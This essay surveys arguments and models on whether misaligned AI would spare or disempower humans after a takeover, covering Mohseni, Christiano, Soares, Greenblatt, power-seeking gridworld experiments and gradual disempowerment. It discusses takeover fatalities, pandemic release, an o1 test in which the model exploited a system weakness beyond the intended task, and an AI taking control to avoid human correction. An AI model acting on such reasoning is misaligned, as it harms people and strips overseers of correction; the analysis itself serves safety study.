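An AI with a bounded goal, such as making a thousand paperclips, could leave people alone without giving up anything it valued. Mohseni attributes a similar point to Matthew Barnett: if people only want to consume, meeting their needs would use few of such an AI's resources, and it would gain little by hurting them. Mohseni agrees as far as consumption goes.

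In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett adds that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier but also less worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in anyone else's way today, so hardly anyone has a reason to fight them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's main governments, people who disliked their policies might have a reason to fight them.

This is a good answer to the worry that an AI would kill people because they threaten it, but a weaker one to the worry that it would want their land. Hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to farmers, loggers and miners, many of whom were not hostile to them. Barnett recognizes a similar danger in the case of wild animals, which die when people clear forests. He expects people to do better than animals because they can negotiate and might use technology to enhance their abilities. AIs might also protect weaker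 minds because they expect later AIs to surpass them. That last reason would help only if AIs thought their treatment of people would affect their own treatment by later AIs.

A bounded goal also has to be bounded in every respect. An AI that wanted to be as certain as possible that it had made a thousand paperclips could keep building better instruments to count them and stronger defences to guard them, because each would make it a little more certain. To stop, it would have to be satisfied with being, say, 99% sure.

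Yudkowsky thinks companies are unlikely to stop at AIs with modest goals. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Even a contented AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. And if training gave an AI a hundred goals, one open-ended goal would be enough to make it want all the Sun's light.

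Yudkowsky also cites a 2024 security test of an early version of OpenAI's o1 model. The model had to break into a program and read hidden text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. The model found another weakness in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the text. This is evidence that training on hard problems can make an AI persistent, but not that its goals are open-ended, because the task ended once the model had the text. His commercial argument is stronger because it requires only one company to build an AI with an open-ended goal, however many others build AIs with modest ones.

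### How much an AI would have to care

An AI with an open-ended goal might still spare people if it gave their welfare enough weight, and Mohseni calculates how much would be enough. In his model, the AI gives a weight of α (alpha) to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal, so α is 0 for an AI indifferent to people and 1 for one that cares only about them.

Suppose the AI doesn't need people, they can't harm it, and it holds all the bargaining power. Each unit of resources lets it achieve κ (kappa) units of its goal, which is Mohseni's measure of capability. If people have just enough resources to match their pre-AI baseline, a small further amount raises their welfare at a rate of *u′* per unit. Giving it to them costs the AI (1 − α)κ per unit and gains it αu′. People therefore end up above their baseline only if αu′ is greater than (1 − α)κ, which means

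α > κ/(κ + u′).

In the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, u′ is *s*/2.718, where *s* is how many times more productive resources become in human hands. If they become 10 times as productive, u′ is about 3.68. For an AI with a capability of 10, the required weight is then 10/13.68, or about 0.73. The same calculation gives these results:

| AI's capability (κ) | Productivity of resources in human hands (s) | Required weight on human welfare |
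|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.73 |

When only the AI improves, the required weight approaches 1, because the AI gives up more and more of its own goal for each unit of resources it leaves to people. When people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the weight stays at 0.73, because people need fewer and fewer resources to live as well as before.

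People's needs can't shrink forever. Feeding someone from a wheat field takes about a thousand times as much sunlight as the 100 watts a body runs on, so technology could cut the energy needed for food about a thousandfold at most. If the AI's capability kept growing after that, the required weight would start to rise again.

Better bargaining by people would help only a little. Mohseni proves that, however the two sides divide the gains, the weight must be at least 0.61 in the first row and 0.994 in the second.

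The required weights depend on the units used to measure capability. If an AI makes 10,000 paperclips from each unit of resources, its capability is 10 when measured in thousands of paperclips, which gives a required weight of 0.73. Measured in single paperclips, its capability is 10,000 and the required weight is 0.9996. Mohseni therefore relies only on the weight's trend towards 1, which holds for any fixed choice of units.

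The trend depends on the AI's goal. In 294 of the thousands of parameter combinations solved, the AI needed people little and bargained well, and people would lose a lot if talks failed. The median required weight in those cases was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, but 0.51 if it didn't.

The formula also shows why a large universe might not protect people. In it, every unit of resources is equally valuable to the AI, however many the AI already has, so a billion more stars would not make Earth less worth taking. They would if each extra star mattered less to the AI than the one before.

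### Whether slight care would be enough

Christiano thinks an AI takeover has something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, not 99%. His main reason, in the comment on Soares's post, is that an AI might care about people very slightly, which could be enough because sparing them would take so little of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he writes that most societies would spend much more than that on preserving nature, helping aliens or respecting gods they doubt exist. Training tends to produce messy preferences, so he expects many AIs to care slightly about the civilization that made them.

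Soares answered that his post was about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but he suspects it would then make an improved imitation of humanity instead of keeping the people who already exist. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might change it a great deal, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

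Christiano has good reasons to doubt that an AI would be perfectly indifferent, but all his examples of generosity that requires few resources come from one species. Soares's worry about imitations is harder to dismiss, because a small concern for people could take many forms, and only some of them would keep anyone alive. The exchange also gives little support to the hope that people would be safe whatever the AI wanted. Christiano thinks a completely indifferent AI could kill people, though he considers this less likely than people dying from conflict between AIs or because of an AI's other preferences.

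Readers of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a 2025 post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, also objected that an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer one more galaxy to having people. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents won't spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples, but will just buy peaches.

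Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of care, a willingness to spend a small fraction of one's resources, however large those resources turn out to be. People often seem to care this way, and he thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy.

At this scale, whether an AI spares people could depend on how it values extra resources. If it valued every doubling of its resources equally, it would lose about 1.4 billionths of a doubling by giving up a billionth of them, so it would spare people if it cared about them even two billionths as much as about doubling its resources. If it instead valued every galaxy equally and that billionth was a whole galaxy, it would spare people only if it valued them more than anything it could do with the galaxy. Nobody knows which kind of preference training would produce.

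### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized nearly all power without honest trade, about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

He estimates that industrial growth is the largest source of extinction risk. He thinks there is an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, so the chance that such a motive would save people is roughly 70%. The odds improve somewhat because AIs might have stronger motives or might not be interested in rapid growth. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

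The fight for control could also kill many people, for example if AIs released a pandemic to weaken resistance. If industrial growth didn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that actively want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. In a later comment he was less optimistic about industrial growth and gave a roughly 35% chance that it would kill more than half of humanity.

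People could also survive in much worse conditions than on a preserved Earth. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in a shelter while industry destroyed the oceans and wildlife would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as computer programs might take only a trillionth. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might choose the option that used the fewest resources, and even people in a shelter would be far worse off than they were before AI.

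### Paying an AI through simulations

Greenblatt's optimism depends heavily on outsiders offering the AI something in return for sparing people. In the same later comment, he gave only a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. But he thought that if the AIs took offers from outsiders seriously, there was a 75% chance that someone would offer enough to persuade them. The offer might come from aliens, or from people in other possible histories.

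*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) defends a version of this idea that uses simulations. Suppose that in some other history people build an AI that shares their goals and become extremely rich. They could simulate AIs that believe they have just defeated humanity, then reward the ones that treat the simulated people kindly. An AI that had really defeated humanity might be unable to tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to be kind too.

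Even a small chance of a reward could be enough. If sparing people takes a billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is in such a simulation, it gains on average from sparing them if the reward is worth more than a millionth of its resources. The people it spares don't need anything to trade, because others provide the reward.

The 2024 post traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted online in 2007. The book *Superintelligence* later called it "anthropic capture". Soares has argued against it in an essay titled "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things".

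The simulators could give the AI a real reward, so the plan isn't simply a trick. But the AI has to consider everyone who might be running simulations, and they may want different things. A reader of Greenblatt's post compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is so great. The usual objection is that there could be many gods, who reward different beliefs. Some simulators might reward the AI for keeping humanity alive on its own planet, while others might prefer an exact copy in storage. An AI unsure what the simulators wanted could scan everyone, keep the data and wait for offers.

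Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered almost as bad as death. He may be right, but the AI would have to guess what the bidders wanted before meeting any of them. Human simulators would also need to have solved the alignment problem in their own history and be willing to spend part of their wealth on people they could never meet.

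## Whether trade preserves people's options or only their comfort

Trade can make people richer while reducing their control over their own lives. If an AI kept people safe in a shelter, or paid them well for their work, they could live comfortably and still have no say in what happened to them.

### Growing richer while deciding less

In this version of the example, the village by the river still harvests 100 bushels a year, but the newcomer upstream never threatens anyone. It offers the villagers 50 bushels a year for control of the river, and they accept. Later it pays another 50 a year for the right to choose the crops, and then another 100 for the land itself. The villagers go on farming the land for their old 100 bushels.

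Every sale was voluntary, and each seemed harmless while the villagers still controlled other decisions. The village now has three times its old income, but the newcomer decides how much water comes down, what grows in the fields and who may build a house. If it chose to flood the valley, the villagers could not stop it.

Tarsney's definition of power doesn't settle whether the village has lost power overall, because the village can now buy things it could never afford before but can no longer do some things it once could. The loss matters most if the villagers ever want something that the newcomer doesn't.

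In the 1880s, a maker of railway carriages built Pullman, a company town outside Chicago, where its workers lived in brick houses with gas and running water. These were better than most workers' homes in the city, but the company owned every building. When business collapsed in 1893, the company cut wages by about a quarter and left rents unchanged. The workers went on strike, and federal troops helped break the strike. A court later ordered the company to sell the houses, but no court could enforce such an order against an AI stronger than any government.

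Owning shares wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose people own 49 of an AI company's 100 voting shares and an AI owns the other 51. People receive 49% of the profits but can never outvote the AI. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025), a mathematical treatment of power in games, describes the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices, which measure a voter's ability to change a collective result. People would score zero on both. If the AI sold them one share, their income from the company would rise by only about 2%, but neither side could pass anything alone, and each would have half the power.

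### Power when one side's gain is the other's loss

Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, propose a measure that covers more than voting. Like the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, it averages how well a player could do over many possible goals, but it also holds fixed what everyone else does:

power = average over possible goals of (best expected reward for that goal, given what the others do).

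Suppose two players can each either claim the same ten unowned fields or wait. If only one claims, it gets all ten. If both claim or both wait, they get five each. Every goal either player might have requires land, and the player's reward under any of these goals is the number of fields it gets, so averaging over goals doesn't change the payoffs.

| What the players do | Power of player A | Power of player B | Total |
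|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A claims and B waits | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Both claim | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When both wait, each gets five fields but could have had ten by claiming, so their powers add up to 20 although there are only ten fields. When both claim, neither can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Stavrianos and Turner prove that this pattern holds in every game where the players' rewards always add up to the same number. Total power is at least that number, because a player's best possible reward is never less than what it actually gets. Total power equals that number only when every player is already doing its best, that is, in a Nash equilibrium. Once everyone plays this well, total power is fixed, so one side can gain power only if the other loses it. An AI that stopped making mistakes would also reduce people's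 power, because they could no longer take advantage of those mistakes.

One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that by this measure players have more total power the worse they all play. Turner answered that the measure reflects something real, since a careless opponent does leave you more openings. But the two players who wait have no more land than the two who claim it, so the extra power consists only of chances that neither takes.

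The result changes if the players want the same thing. Suppose people and an AI both want a bridge or both want a well, with equal probability, and always get the same reward. The AI can build only bridges. Together they can build a bridge worth 10 to each player, but people have to dig a well alone, and it is worth only 4 to each player. Each player's power is then (10 + 4)/2 = 7. If the AI learns to dig and the well also becomes worth 10, each player's power rises to 10, so the AI's new ability increases people's power as much as its own.

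Trade falls between these two cases, because both sides gain from an exchange but disagree about the price. Stavrianos and Turner have no theorem for such games. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, suggests that power becomes less scarce as the players' goals become more alike, but it leaves the exact relationship open. Another reader pointed out that people can invent new moves in life, unlike in most games. This supports the economists' case, since trade often spreads inventions that give everyone more options.

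The measure also takes the other side's behaviour as given, which is a bigger problem for the question of trade. While the newcomer pays the village 300 bushels, the villagers can put 300 bushels towards any goal, so they count as powerful. If the newcomer stopped paying and left them with 30, their power would drop to 30, although they had done nothing differently. Turner writes that he first thought of defining power as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. By that stricter standard, the village would have had only 30 all along, because the newcomer could stop paying. The stricter standard seems better for judging whether people keep their options, because it doesn't count the AI's present generosity as their own power.

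### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a similar measure in small computer simulations. They put two agents, standing for a human and an AI, in a maze with 31 open cells. Each agent's goal assigned a random value to every combination of the two agents' positions, and the two goals were unrelated. The human agent learned first, as if no AI existed. The AI then learned with the human's behaviour fixed. Harris and Suo repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's average power in every combination of positions.

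They then measured the correlation between the two agents' power. A correlation of 1 would mean that positions that gave one agent more power always gave the other more too, and −1 would mean that they always gave the other less. They ran the maze with short-sighted agents, which cared almost only about the next few steps, and with far-sighted ones.

| | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
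|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were unrelated. Blocking made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed, because both did better by keeping apart, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. The AI had the most power when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and this advantage appeared quite suddenly as Harris and Suo made the agents more far-sighted.

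In an earlier experiment on a grid of nine cells, the correlation between the agents' powers was about −0.5 when their goals were unrelated and 1 when their goals were identical. It rose to zero when the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, although that figure depended on how the experimenters mixed related and unrelated goals.

These are early results from very small worlds, and the human agent is easy to exploit because it never adapts to the AI. The experiments support the claim that unrelated goals can lead to conflict, but they don't test whether trade would reduce it, because neither agent can make an offer or produce anything. They also represent goals as rewards. Turner added a warning against this when he republished Stavrianos's post on his website, because a reward in training changes how an AI behaves without necessarily becoming what the AI wants.

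### Helping one person at another's expense

Gladstone AI, where Harris did this work, later released its software, POWERplay. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that add a third agent. An AI assistant helps a user in a grid of 25 cells, and a bystander moves around the same grid. Boxes and walls can block both of them. The assistant has no instructions to help or harm the bystander.

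Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's influence by how much its next three moves affect what happens. A bystander that chooses at random between left and right has one bit of influence if the two choices lead to different places, and none if a box forces it to the same place either way. They count the bystander as disempowered when it has less influence than it would if the assistant acted at random.

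Some assistants were trained to increase the user's influence, and others to work out the user's goal and serve it. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
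| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants was hostile. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving the box would never have helped the user. An indifferent AI might treat people in much the same way. Assistants that served the user's goal often froze the bystander when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference.

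A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. Among assistants trained to increase the user's influence, those that could move any box disempowered the bystander less often than those that had to stand next to a box to move it. They had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. An AI with better technology might also find it easier to leave people room to act. These percentages don't measure how much influence the bystander lost, though.

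Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the combined influence of user and bystander. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary influence-seeking assistant had harmed the bystander, the new training increased the bystander's influence in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved less. The bystander had nothing to sell and no way to resist, so it kept its options only because the assistant gave them weight.

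### The ability to correct an AI

Mohseni accepts that an AI with a goal it can fully meet would have little reason to harm people who care only about consumption. But he argues that it would still have a reason to take control from people who also want to be able to correct it.

In his model, people give a weight of *c* to control and 1 − *c* to consumption. If they have full control, they correct the AI with probability ρ (rho), and a corrected AI loses the full value it places on its goal. That value, *g*, is at most 1, however capable the AI is. As before, α is the weight the AI gives to human welfare.

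Leaving people in control costs the AI (1 − α)ρg, the expected loss to its own goal. It gains αc, because it cares to some extent about people and they value control. If the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power, it leaves them in control only when the gain is at least as large as the cost, which means

α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c).

Suppose people value control and consumption equally, so c is 0.5, and g is 1. If they would correct the AI half the time, it has to give their welfare a weight of at least 0.5 for them to keep control by agreement. If they would certainly correct it, the required weight rises to 0.67. If they would never want to correct it, ρ is zero and so is the required weight. Better oversight therefore makes control harder to keep by agreement, because the AI has more to lose from it.

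The result depends on how much of its goal's value the AI loses when people correct it. If people used their control only to make it move a factory, and it lost a tenth of that value, the required weight in the first example would fall from 0.5 to about 0.09. Mohseni also assumes that no rise in consumption could make up for losing all control. The result therefore doesn't cover people who would gladly give up every large decision for a comfortable life. Many people might accept that trade, but they would then depend on the AI never changing the terms.

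### Institutions that need people less

People could lose control without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work and thought, this reason weakens.

A government that needs soldiers and tax revenue has reasons to keep its citizens healthy, educate them and listen to their complaints. If machines did the fighting and AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government could ignore its citizens at less risk. Each replacement might be sensible on its own, like each of the village's sales, and AIs and people might go on trading peacefully throughout.

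Mohseni supports the argument with evidence that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on taxing them. The political scientist Michael Ross examined data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Citizens of Qatar, for example, pay no income tax and receive free schooling and healthcare, but they can't vote out their ruler. Norway has also earned a lot from oil but remains a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. Later research that followed individual countries over longer periods found much less evidence that oil made them less democratic.

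So governments can keep serving people they don't need. Most pensioners no longer work, yet they often benefit from elections because they vote. But younger voters, like the citizens around Hanson's retiree, expect to grow old too. It is harder to predict how long voting would protect people if nobody's work mattered and AIs ran the ministries that carried out the voters' decisions.

Economists can also fairly reply that, historically, wealth and choice have usually grown together. A person with savings can leave a bad employer, move to another city, study or hire a lawyer. In 1820 roughly one adult in ten could read, and now almost nine in ten can. South Korea and Taiwan grew rich through trade under authoritarian governments, and both later became democracies.

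These cases don't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of being needed. South Korea's military-backed government agreed to free presidential elections in June 1987, after weeks of mass protests, and workers then held thousands of strikes in the factories on which the country's exports depended. The workers had become rich enough to organize, and the country still needed them. An AI that did most of the work would make people richer, but they would no longer be needed. Qatar is closer to that case. Its citizens have gained more than comfort, since they have far more personal choices than their grandparents had, including where to study and travel, but they have little say over the state.

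### What happens when the other side turns hostile

The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) argues in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* that economists overlook this kind of loss because they study small changes under normal conditions, while political power depends on what happens in the worst case. He defines autonomy roughly as the ability "to survive and pursue your plans even when others behave adversarially towards ...". This is close to the stricter standard of power that Turner considered and dropped.

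One of Ngo's examples is trade between the United States and China. Trade made goods cheaper for Americans, but it moved so much manufacturing abroad that, he writes, most American military supply chains now depend on Chinese production. China depends on the United States too, but Ngo thinks the United States is more dependent in the areas that matter most in a conflict. In 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets during a dispute over tariffs, and Ford briefly stopped work at a Chicago factory because it had run short of magnets.

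A rare threat can also affect everyday behaviour. Ngo describes a tyrant who occasionally executes people who seem disloyal, which leads his subjects to punish dissidents themselves to prove their loyalty. An AI that once cut off a city's electricity might never need to do it again, and records of its later trades would look peaceful.

A reader replied that free trade is itself a liberty, because a tariff stops people from buying what they choose, and that a country that wants its own factories can pay for them. Both points are fair, but a choice that helps each buyer can still leave the whole country with fewer options. Each person who bought food, medicine or advice from an AI would gain a choice, but together they might lose the ability to live without the AI.

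Ngo doesn't apply his argument to AI in any detail. He lists paying AIs to cooperate among the ideas he thinks rely too heavily on economics, but doesn't explain why. He also admits that people who think like economists have made some of the better forecasts about AI. His argument is therefore a good reason to ask what people could still do if an AI stopped cooperating, but it doesn't show that trade would leave them helpless.

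### Cattle, foxes and mitochondria

Some very unequal partnerships have lasted for thousands or even billions of years. Biologists call a relationship between species a mutualism if both benefit, and they usually measure benefit by survival and reproduction. By that measure, cattle have benefited greatly from people. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while the last known member of their wild ancestor species, the aurochs, died in Poland in 1627.

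But farmers decide where cattle live, which of them breed and when they die. People's need for milk and meat has kept the species alive without giving any cow a say, so people can take only limited comfort from being needed. Korean workers could strike for better terms, but cows can't threaten to withhold their milk. Better feeding hasn't given cattle more choices either, although they are a poor test of whether wealth brings choice because they can't own or spend anything.

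A stronger partner can also change what the weaker one wants. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, scientists bred the tamest foxes in each generation. By the sixth generation, some whimpered for human attention and licked the scientists' hands. An AI that influenced how people raised their children might produce people who were content with a comfortable life with few decisions to make. We would learn little about what they had lost by asking them whether they felt worse off.

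Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. The host cells still depend on them almost completely. Yet most of the bacteria's genes moved into the host's nucleus or disappeared, and human mitochondria now have only 37 genes. As Mohseni points out, this put the host in control. He adds that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria altogether after it acquired another way to do the job it still needed them for.

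Mitochondria have kept a little influence. In some plants, their genes can stop the plant from making pollen, which helps the mitochondria because they are inherited mainly through seeds. The plants have in turn evolved genes that restore pollen production. But the partnership as a whole suggests that even an AI that depended completely on people might come to control nearly everything about how those people lived.

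Mohseni thinks that people in a lasting partnership with a far stronger AI could end up domesticated, an outcome supporters of trade hope to avoid. Unlike bacteria or cattle, people can see which decisions they are giving up, and they can refuse to sell some of them at any price. Democracies already do this when they forbid citizens to sell their votes, even if the sale would leave both buyer and seller better off.
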